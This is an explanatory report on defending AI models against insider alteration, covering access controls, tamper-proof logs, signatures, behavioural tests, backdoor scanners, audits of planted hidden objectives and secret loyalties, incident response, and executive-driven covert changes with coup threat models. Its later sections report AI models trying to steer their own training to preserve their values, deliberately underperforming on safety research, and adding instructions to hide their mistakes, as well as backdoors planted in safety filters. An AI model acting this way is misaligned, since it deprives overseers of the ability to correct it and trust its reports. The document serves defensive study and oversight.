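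The 24-hour wait at SL4 applies to changes to the software people use to access the weights. It gives several colleagues time to see a proposed change and block it. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The same delay would suit changes to training data, where a day hardly matters, but it would be too slow for an urgent correction to a prompt.

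RAND based the levels on expert judgement and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance test. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

### What carries over from theft to alteration

RAND designed the levels to prevent the theft of weights, and its report leaves protecting a model's integrity out of scope. But some of the measures work equally well against copying a file and replacing one, such as giving fewer people access, making that access expire and requiring approval that nobody can bypass. RAND also recommends a "gold image", a read-only copy of approved software that the organisation regularly compares with the copies in use. It notes that developers could extend this method to protect integrity more broadly. The approved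 system prompt would be an obvious thing to include.

Other measures protect only against theft. RAND suggests limiting the data that can leave the secure environment, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. One of its suggested designs restricts only this outgoing data and lets authorised users upload code and data freely. That would make theft much harder but would hardly hinder an insider who wants to poison the model, because poisoning involves sending data in.

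The two-approval rule also has a gap. RAND's list of sensitive interactions covers the weights, the code that can reach them, and settings that affect security, but not the system prompt or the training data. A developer could plausibly meet SL3 and still allow one employee to change what its public chatbot tells people. Anyone who uses the levels to judge the risk of alteration should check the controls on the system prompt and training data separately.

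### The limits of dividing up knowledge

Limiting what people know, such as how a developer filters its training data, can support limits on what they can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this division of knowledge compartmentalisation and make it the central principle for protecting a company's research methods. Like the 2024 levels, their framework concerns theft, but an attacker who wants to alter a model needs much of the same knowledge as a thief does.

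They consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate knowledge of research methods completely. Weights are a huge file that a company can keep on guarded servers, but a research method may fit into a short conversation or appear on a screen that someone walks past. Everyone who worked on the method also remembers it. An internal AI assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may also reveal restricted material to employees who aren't authorised to see it.

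The burden grows quickly at higher levels. Informal sharing on a need-to-know basis is enough at the second of the five levels, while the fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so the fifth level would change how they work. The experts consulted mostly agreed that strict measures gave protection but were expensive, and they disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense.

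Compartments can also weaken two-person approval. A reviewer who knows nothing about a dataset's purpose cannot tell whether an odd example belongs there. If only five people have clearance for a project, they will constantly review each other's work, and it will no longer be possible to pick a stranger at random as the reviewer. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers see the purpose and history of a change, but let only a much smaller group see the details of the defences, such as which samples the security team will inspect.

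### What the large developers say they do

The large developers have published little about insiders, and most of it concerns theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation by two people. It has also been unusually clear about what its protections don't cover. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) as excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of ASL-3, its security standard for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's reason was that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues' example is people who work with a state's intelligence service, so ASL-3 leaves out some of the insiders who could do the most harm.

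OpenAI's framework says that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. This statement sets an aim but doesn't describe what the company does. OpenAI gave more detail in 2024, when it said that access to the research storage holding its model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time.

The other three companies' 2025 frameworks were less specific. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to decide how well to protect weights from theft. The passage on internal use that Delaney and colleagues cite is about models that might undermine human control, not about employees. Meta promised to restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to protect them from hacking and theft. xAI designed its security to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. That standard would not have covered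 the best-known alteration of xAI's own chatbot, because the employee edited a prompt rather than stealing anything.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. But the report covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded threats that depend on people's intentional wrongdoing, so METR's review is not evidence that the company could stop a human insider.

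Incidents can also show how well access controls work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April and contained the problem within 90 minutes.

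The contractors used the models, and nothing in the account suggests that they altered one. But the case shows that a company can restrict its own staff carefully and still overlook the people who rate its models' answers. Anthropic admitted that its February assessment had not considered the platforms those people use as a source of risk. After finding that safety filters on those platforms had been off, it raised its February rating of one risk from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that the gap in the filters had lasted eleven months before the company disclosed it.

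Outside researchers tested a different safeguard in July 2026, when they tried and failed to get an edit into OpenAI's code repository. The result is mildly encouraging, though nobody has said whether a reviewer rejected the edit or never looked at it.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report tests in which someone with an insider's access, and perhaps a foreign government's help, tries to get past the controls. A customer can ask its supplier three simpler questions: how many people can change the model or its instructions alone, when an outsider last tried to do so with an employee's login, and whether the attempt worked.

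## Detecting an unauthorised change and undoing it

A harmful change that gets past a reviewer stays in place until someone notices and reverses it. The easiest checks compare records, which takes a computer a few seconds. Testing how the system behaves takes more work, and searching a model's weights for something hidden is the hardest and least reliable check. It makes sense to begin with the records, because comparing them can reveal a direct edit to a live prompt, which is the quickest change for one person to make.

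### Logs and comparisons

A log is of little use if the person who made a change can also erase the record of it. Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among the basic protections for AI infrastructure. One way to do this is to send each entry immediately to a separate computer that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. A different team should run that computer. The computer should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving, because if an administrator switches off logging, the only trace is a gap in the log.

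The organisation can also chain the entries together by including in each one a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who alters entry 500 then has to alter entry 501 to match, then 502, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints. To detect this, the organisation can give the latest fingerprint to another team each day, and that team can later check whether it still matches the log.

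A program can compare the running system prompt with the approved version every minute. It should check the complete instructions the model receives, because the outdated text that xAI blamed in July 2025 came from a software update, not from the published prompt. The program can first blank out parts that change legitimately, such as the date or a customer's name. Nobody who edits the prompt should be able to edit the program.

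Comparing the running version with the approved one takes little effort and can prevent many wrong answers. Suppose the false returns policy in the earlier example had been an unapproved edit to the retailer's prompt. If reversing it still took an hour, noticing it within a minute instead of five days would have cut the wrong answers from 7,260 to about 61. The comparison would not have helped if a colleague had approved the edit, because the two versions would then have matched.

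### What a signature proves

The equivalent check for a file of weights is to compare its checksum, or fingerprint, with the one the developer recorded when training ended. But someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded checksum.

A digital signature removes this weakness by using two linked keys. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, ideally kept in a device it cannot be copied from. Every server holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Before loading the weights, the server recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature against it and refuses the file if they do not match. To get altered weights loaded, an insider would need the private key or the ability to switch off the check on the servers.

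A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show how the model behaves. If an insider poisons the training data before the developer signs the finished model, the poisoned model will pass every later signature check. A signature could not have exposed the altered version of XZ Utils either, because the attacker was entitled to publish it.

The developer can narrow this gap by signing earlier steps too. If it signs the dataset, the training code, the settings and each checkpoint, investigators can establish which inputs produced a model and who approved them, but they still have to work out whether those inputs were sound.

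### Test questions, users and published prompts

Behavioural tests can catch some unauthorised changes even when the records look normal. The organisation keeps a fixed set of questions and asks them after every change, and once a day in case a supplier has changed the model. Chatbots vary their wording, so the organisation should ask each question several times and compare how often particular content appears in the answers. The retailer might ask 200 questions five times each, about returns, refund limits, complaints and rival shops.

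If an edit altered 1% of answers on every subject, those 1,000 answers would almost certainly include an altered one. If it altered only the answers about one brand of kettle, and no question mentioned kettles, the test would miss the edit however often the retailer ran it. The choice of subjects therefore matters more than the number of questions. Some of the questions should be secret and change regularly, because an insider who knows them all can exempt them from the edit.

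Users ask about far more subjects than any test covers, and they exposed Grok's altered instructions in February 2025. A button for reporting a strange answer should save the conversation and the versions of the prompt and model used. Staff can then compare complaint rates between versions, which makes it easier to tell a real fault from the usual complaints.

Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do after the May incident, also lets outsiders look for suspicious wording. It works best alongside the internal comparison, because only the organisation can see the running version.

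Banerjee and Aarne also recommend an approach called AI control, which uses live monitoring to detect and block harmful behaviour because a developer may never be certain that a model is sound. The retailer could run a separate program that holds any refund above $50 until a person has looked at it, whatever the assistant's instructions are.

### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

A model may have a hidden behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Researchers test how well audits work by planting such a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. The results depend heavily on what the auditors know beforehand.

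In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting its automated grader's mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then examined the model, knowing that they were looking for something concerning but not what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

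Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They told the agent that each model had a planted behaviour and allowed it ten guesses.

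The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, and the continuations sometimes included material that the model avoided in conversation. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions.

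Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. One tool, intended to make models more honest, cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them. A developer should not expect internal access alone to be enough to detect an unauthorised change.

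These rates are probably higher than an agent would achieve in a real investigation, where nobody confirms that there is something to find or checks ten guesses against the right answer. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. The gap between that and 35.5% suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the models chosen for the test.

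In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a kind of loyalty closer to what a political insider might want. Their models favoured one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time with those users, and the models behaved normally elsewhere. Lamerton and Roger ran five fixed tests, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties, and varied how much the auditor knew.

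| What the auditor knew | Share of test answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and when the loyalty appears | 0% |
| The same, and whom the model favours, but not when | 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model |

Each figure comes from only 30 answers per test and model, so the rates above zero are uncertain. The zeros are more consistent, because they held for every test and every trained model. When auditors knew both the politician and the condition, an automated tool brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But one model without such training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

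Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how concerning 100 random examples from each dataset were. In a dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. In one with 3.1% poison, one of the three examples with the highest rating was poisoned. A sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain 12 or 13 poisoned examples on average, so the monitor probably missed several. But one correctly flagged example is enough to start an investigation. *Phantom Transfer* showed that subtler poison can evade such a monitor, so a clean result should not end the investigation if there are other reasons for suspicion.

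A blind test at Anthropic had a more encouraging result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher using an automated agent correctly distinguished these three models from two harmless ones within two hours.

The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteur models. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it then averaged the scores of thousands of conversations, which hid that evidence. The researcher found the other two models by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Any organisation that uses automated tests can do the same at little expense by having a person read the 20 most alarming answers, even when the average looks fine.

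Real audits have missed serious problems that nobody planted. After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. A developer should therefore treat a clean audit as one piece of evidence and keep other checks running.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Auditors who talk to a model can only find a backdoor if they happen to meet the condition that triggers it. Scanners look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. In TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, teams built such scanners and submitted them for testing on models the teams had not seen. The teams had practised on example models, so they knew roughly what sort of backdoor to expect.

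Two detection methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

The programme scored scanners by how often they ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect scanner would score 1. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best entries all scored 1. Not all of them kept that score when the evaluators tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Some scores fell sharply, the lowest to about 0.5. Weaker backdoors are not always much harder to find, though. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical score fell by less than 0.05 in the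 same kind of comparison.

Harmless differences in training can also mislead a scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of each model's weight changes removed the false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. Before acting on an alarm, a developer that buys a scanner should test it on several clean models that the developer has trained in its usual way.

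Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner that needs no knowledge of the backdoor. Poisoned models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. The scanner collects these fragments, then ranks short pieces of text by how strongly they take over the model's attention and narrow its possible answers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 25%.

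The scanner may work less well when the harmful response varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the internal activity of two models, made that text stand out. It also singled out politically sensitive Chinese topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a result the researchers attribute to deliberate censorship in post-training. This is a rare case of such a tool identifying a behaviour that its testers had not planted.

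Model size remains the main obstacle. TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Microsoft tested its scanner only up to 14 billion, far below the size of the most advanced models. The scanners also need the model's files, so a deployer that reaches its model over the internet cannot run them and has to ask the supplier what it scanned and what it found.

### Monitoring what staff do

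An organisation can also use software to look for suspicious activity on staff accounts. The software learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when that changes, for example when an engineer opens a dataset she has never used or an account logs in from two countries within an hour. This can catch both disloyal employees and outsiders using stolen logins.

Most alerts will concern innocent people because few staff are malicious. Suppose a company uses software to monitor 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. The software detects 80% of the malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 5 × 80% = 4 true alerts and 4,995 × 1% ≈ 50 false ones. Only four of about 54 alerts, or 7%, point to a malicious person, and one malicious person goes undetected.

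Checking 54 alerts at two hours each would take one investigator nearly three weeks, which is manageable if it happens once a year. If the software flags a new 1% every month, it will produce about 600 false alerts a year, and investigators will soon start closing them unread. Buyers should therefore ask what period a vendor's false-alarm rate covers.

A second, independent and equally accurate check would raise the share of correct alerts to 86%, because about 3.2 of the true alerts and 0.5 of the false ones would remain. Real checks are seldom independent, though. For example, an engineer who works at night because of a new baby may look unusual on several measures at once.

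Monitoring only the 20 people who can change the model would put far fewer people under surveillance and produce one false alert in every five rounds, few enough for investigators to examine each one properly. Each alert would be no more likely to be correct, though, if those 20 people are as honest as everyone else. An alert about the system itself is better, because a mismatch between the running prompt and the approved one shows that something has changed, without anyone having to guess at a colleague's intentions.

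Monitoring employees causes problems besides false alarms. The people who run the monitoring software can see a great deal about their colleagues and could hide what they do, so another team should log and review what they look at. Staff should know what the company records. After an alert, someone should ask the employee a neutral question, such as why they needed a file, before anyone treats the alert as evidence of wrongdoing.

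### Responding in the right order

Once a check has found something, haste can destroy evidence and delay can prolong the harm. Suppose the retailer's comparison program finds a sentence in the running prompt that nobody approved, and the log shows that Dana's account added it. The retailer should act in this order:

1. Freeze changes. An engineer suspends all releases, including scheduled ones, so that nobody can add another edit or overwrite this one.
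2. Preserve evidence. The engineer copies the altered prompt, the logs, the permission settings and the affected conversations to a place that Dana's account cannot reach. This comes before the repair, which might overwrite them.
3. Restore the last trusted version. The engineer checks its fingerprint and asks the fixed test questions again.
4. Withdraw access. The retailer closes Dana's account, ends any session that is still logged in, and changes every password the account could read. A new password alone may not shut out someone who has stolen an open session.
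5. Find what else the account touched. A colleague goes through its other edits, approvals, automated jobs and new permissions.
6. Tell users. The retailer explains which answers were wrong, over what period, and what customers should now do.

The order of these steps can change with the circumstances. If the suspect is an administrator who could lift the freeze, the company should withdraw their access at the same time as it freezes changes. If the assistant is giving advice that could injure someone, the company should take it offline before anyone copies anything. Telling users comes last because the company needs to know what to tell them, but people who may be acting on dangerous advice need a warning at once, even an incomplete one.

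The log shows that the edit came from Dana's account, but a thief may have used her login, or a stranger may have talked her into making the change. Someone should ring her on the number the company already holds and ask what she remembers. If a stranger phoned her, details of the call could reveal who else the stranger has approached. Nobody under suspicion should lead the investigation, so the plan needs a named deputy for each role.

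The search for other changes should go beyond the account's own edits. An altered assistant may have saved false notes to its memory, written code that is now in use, or produced answers that staff used to train another model. Restoring the prompt does not remove any of these. The formula for affected replies gives a first estimate of the damage, but searching the saved conversations is better because it also shows which customers to contact.

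### How far back the last trusted version lies

Restoring a trusted version is simple only if the organisation knows which version to trust. Even the latest approved version may be unsafe if the suspect helped to approve it. A cautious investigator finds the date of the earliest suspicious act and restores a version from before it. If the insider was patient, that could mean a version from before they had access. The table compares how this applies to three kinds of change.

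| | Prompt edit | Fine-tuned update | Poisoned early training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last trusted version | The previous approved prompt, perhaps days old | The previous release, perhaps weeks old | A model that never learned from the data, perhaps many months old |
| What the organisation loses by going back | A few later edits | The improvements in the update | Most of a model generation |
| What else may be affected | The assistant's saved notes and recent answers | Other models fine-tuned on the same data | Every model built from the same base or trained on its answers |
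| How the change could return | Another program adds the text again | Someone reuses the dataset or grader | The developer retrains without finding the poison |

Repairing a model trained on poisoned early data, instead of going back to a version from before the poisoning, may leave the backdoor in place. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. In a TrojAI test on models that classify street signs, one of the stronger repair methods still let the attack work about 7% of the time. Repair may be acceptable as a temporary measure for a low-stakes assistant, but a backdoor that works even 7% of the time would be unacceptable in a coding assistant used by banks.

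Restarting the training from an earlier checkpoint may not save much either. Suppose pre-training takes 90 days and the data contains 250 poisoned documents in random order. On average, the model will train on the first of them after about 90 ÷ 251 days, or less than nine hours, so almost every checkpoint will have learned from some of the poison. If the poison instead came in one batch on day 60, a developer that had recorded the order of the data, which takes very few resources, could restart from day 59 and keep about two thirds of the work.

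Going back a whole generation is also risky, because the older model may perform worse, lack recent safety fixes or no longer work with the software around it. A developer might therefore run the older model for sensitive customers and the newer one under strict live monitoring for everyone else, while training a clean replacement. It would have to tell customers which model they were getting.

None of this is possible if the company has deleted the old versions. In Banerjee and Aarne's invented scenario, the company took nine months to discover that its coding assistant was compromised, so a rule to delete old models after 90 days would have left it with no clean version to restore. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The larger problem is security, because a thief could steal any of the old copies,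 so each needs the same protection as the current one.

Developers and deployers should rehearse a rollback at least once a year, using a version several months old. The rehearsal will show whether the file still loads, whether its signature is still valid and who has permission to restore it. A deployer should also ask its supplier how long older versions stay available, because it cannot roll back to a model the supplier has retired.

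## When the person making the change runs the organisation

Safeguards against insiders mostly depend on someone who can refuse a bad change or report it to a superior. But a chief executive has no superior among the staff, and everyone who might refuse depends on the chief executive for their job. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for this reason. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence reviews of their own conduct.

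Suppose the retailer's chief executive secretly owns part of a kettle company and wants the shopping assistant to recommend its kettles. Dana writes the instruction, the product manager approves it and an engineer releases it, so the change follows the rules. If one of them objects, the chief executive can appoint a different reviewer, grant an exception for an urgent campaign, or announce that promoting this brand is company policy. The log will show that three people handled the edit and that it was properly approved.

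The chief executive doesn't need a login for any of this, so he would not appear in an inventory of people who can change the assistant on their own. The inventory should therefore also record who can give orders to those people and who can dismiss them. Pressure from above also weakens review. The careful reviewer in the earlier calculation missed one harmful change in ten. If that reviewer gave way to a direct order half the time, 55% of the chief executive's harmful changes would get through (the 50% approved under orders, plus a tenth of the other 50%).

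### What "unauthorised" means when the leader agrees

Banerjee and Aarne count secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. If they counted only changes that the leader had not approved, a leader could make any change acceptable by approving it. The 2026 workshop paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly distinguishes overt loyalties, such as an instruction in a published specification of how a model should behave, from loyalties that nobody discloses to operators, auditors or users.

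It helps to ask whether the organisation's rules let the leader order the change, and whether the people affected could find out.

| Change | Could the leader order it? | Could users find out? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published editorial stance | Yes | Yes | Legitimate direction, even if many people dislike it |
| An undisclosed instruction favouring the owner | Often | No | Covert alteration |
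| A hidden disposition trained into the weights | Perhaps, on paper | No, and tests may miss it too | Covert alteration that is harder to undo |

A newspaper may favour a political party, and a company may say openly that its chatbot does the same. Customers can then discount the answers or go elsewhere. The disclosure has to be easy to find, because almost nobody will read a sentence on page 40 of the terms of service. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that human organisations already blur the difference between editorial standards and enforced loyalty, and that autonomous AI could remove that difference. An editor who wants a slanted story needs journalists to write it, and one of them may resign or tell a rival paper.

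The kettle instruction is different because customers think they are getting a neutral recommendation. Secrecy alone doesn't make an instruction wrong. The retailer also has good reason to hide the rules it uses to spot fraudulent refunds, but it can say that such rules exist and show them to an auditor. The chief executive could not do that with the kettle instruction, which works only while customers don't know about it. The February 2025 instruction that made Grok ignore criticism of its owner has the same problem, whoever ordered it.

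A disposition in a model's weights isn't written as text that a colleague could read, and later models may inherit it. The chief executive's approval of the training run doesn't make it legitimate, because he cannot consent on behalf of users. Criminal law may not help much, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns access without authorisation, and an executive can usually grant authorisation.

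In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the workshop paper, reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The summary uses "secret loyalty" only for something a person has deliberately caused, so Grok's behaviour would not count if xAI's account is right. The effect on users was the same whether or not anyone intended it. If a company discovers such behaviour and chooses not to disclose it, it seems fair to treat that choice as covert alteration.

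### Whether a leader would have a motive

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power, and they count secret loyalties to the heads of institutions among the main risk factors. The combined argument of their paper, Banerjee and Aarne, and the workshop paper has four premises, all of which must hold for the danger to be serious: leaders could have a motive, few people would need to cooperate, training could instil the loyalty, and the loyalty could escape detection.

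Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in AI capability, when one company's leaders might control systems far stronger than anyone else's. A chief executive could then use models loyal to them to sway public debate or pursue private interests. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them, much as a backdoored model behaves well when tested.

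But the leaders in these cases committed fraud to protect profits and reputations, and none of them was trying to take over a country. Three famous scandals also don't show how many equally powerful executives behaved honestly. The premise is therefore convincing for modest aims, such as burying criticism or favouring a side business, which require only ordinary vanity or greed. It remains conjecture for a coup, though it would take only one leader with that ambition.

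### How many people would have to help

Anyone who wanted to seize power used to need soldiers, officials and office staff, and any of them could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this check weakens if AI can do these people's work. If each helper has a 10% chance of exposing a scheme, the chance of exposure is 96% with 30 helpers (1 − 0.9³⁰) but 19% with two.

AI companies are already moving in this direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that by November its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work there each week, and people read about 50 of them. The paper estimates that staff review at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity.

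The best objection is that most of this work is routine. According to the same report, people still set the broad direction of research and make the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. A leader who had an agent prepare the training data would still have to get the altered model past the teams that test and release it. The leader's instructions to the agent would also leave a written record, and the agent might refuse them, though a "helpful-only" model would be less likely to. A leader probably needs fewer helpers than before, but still needs some. A log of instructions to internal agents is useful only if executives cannot edit it.

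### Whether training could instil the loyalty

Lamerton and Roger trained open models to have a narrow loyalty to one politician. Models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters learned it about equally well, but it took far more training than a simple backdoor, which the same models learned almost perfectly from fewer than 1,000 examples. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model supported the wrong politician, usually one similar to the intended politician, in 19% of test conversations designed to check for this error. A leader who tried this might end up with a model that also favoured his rivals.

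*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes such loyalties by how often they are active and how freely the model chooses what to do. With the narrowest, the model gives one fixed response to a single password. With the broadest, it does whatever would help its master most, in every conversation. Researchers have built only narrow kinds, and according to the paper, it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. This is the strongest objection to the premise, because the scenarios about seizing power mostly depend on the broad kinds.

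Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this. They add that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty may need the same method of attack, and that the main difference is the model's capability, so their judgement needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

Recent models have shown some of the missing abilities. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a pseudonymous forum post by N8 Programs (2026), collects examples from three models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes further cases that OpenAI disclosed, in which models added instructions to their own working summaries to conceal mistakes.

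N8 Programs calls these "sparks of scheming" and does not think they are coherent enough to count as actual scheming. None of the examples involved loyalty to a person, but they still weaken Banerjee and Aarne's reassurance, because a model that can hide its own mistakes has some of the abilities it would need to hide such loyalty. On present evidence, a leader could probably get a model that favours him in chosen situations, but nobody has shown that he could get one that consistently works for him using its own judgement.

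### Whether anyone would notice

Outside testers mostly missed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, and Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to tell some deliberately misaligned models from ordinary ones. Live monitoring may not catch what these tests miss, because an insider can also corrupt the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter, with side effects too small for attack testing to reveal. A leader also decides which tests the company runs and who sees the results.

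The objection, which comes from the workshop paper itself, is that a secret loyalty always favours a particular person, and this gives defenders a place to start. An auditor can make a short list of people with the power to arrange one, beginning with the company's own executives, and compare the model's answers about each with its answers about similar people elsewhere. In one such comparison, Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers in 18% of tests that named the politician it favoured and in 4% to 8% of tests that named others.

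That result is encouraging, but the testers also knew the condition that triggered the loyalty. An auditor who suspects the chief executive would still have to guess that condition, and would do much better with access to the training data. The premise therefore holds fairly well when outsiders can only test the company's model, but much less well when independent auditors can examine how the company trained it.

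### Specifications and records

A published specification gives outsiders something to compare with the model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as an in-depth account of the personality the company wants Claude to have. A leader can leave a secret instruction out of such a document, so the specification should include a promise that no undisclosed instruction or training favours the company's owners or executives. A leader could still break this promise, but that would make it a false statement, which staff, customers and regulators can act on.

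Records of who changed what are only effective against a leader if they also name the person who asked for each change. Otherwise, the kettle instruction will look like Dana's idea. Someone outside the leader's control also has to hold a copy, because a chief executive can order an administrator to delete a log.

Training is harder to record than a prompt. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the whole model and its data at every training step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. A copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving one copy a day during a 90-day run would take only 180 terabytes. Keeping the training data, along with a fingerprint of each batch, would show which data the model was trained on between copies. An auditor could not easily repeat the run to check it, because training the same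 model twice does not give exactly the same result.

### Auditors and boards

An auditor needs access to the training data, the code and the saved copies of the model, and must be able to choose what to examine without warning the company. Independence from the company is just as important. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from consulting for the company than from auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An AI auditor should therefore answer to the board or a public body, sell the company no other services, and be free to report when the company refuses access. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that governments should get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer of the system being tested.

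If an audit is voluntary, the leader can end it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Companies can also try to influence whether audits become compulsory. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop US states from requiring independent evaluations. The final proposal may differ from the leaked text Wiblin relies on, and Wiblin is openly campaigning for more pressure on AI companies.

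The board is the only body inside a company that can dismiss its chief executive, but that power does not guarantee effective oversight. Enron's directors set aside the company's code of conduct so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with it. A board may also be unable to make a dismissal last, whether or not the decision was right. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

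A board that wants to control changes to a model needs its own sources of information. The heads of security and internal audit should report to a committee of independent directors, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss them without the committee's consent. If an executive requests an exception to the change rules, the request should go to the same committee, with a copy to the auditor within a day. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also argues that controls on access to training should apply to executives.

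None of this works if the leader controls most of the votes and can replace the directors, or if the owner of a small firm is its only director. Protection then has to come from outside the firm, for example from a model supplier whose terms forbid hidden promotion, or from consumer law.

### People who report wrongdoing

When a leader gets a change approved through the proper process, the records may show nothing wrong, and the employee who has to carry out the change will probably be the first to notice a problem. That employee needs a way to report it to someone other than the leader or the leader's subordinates.

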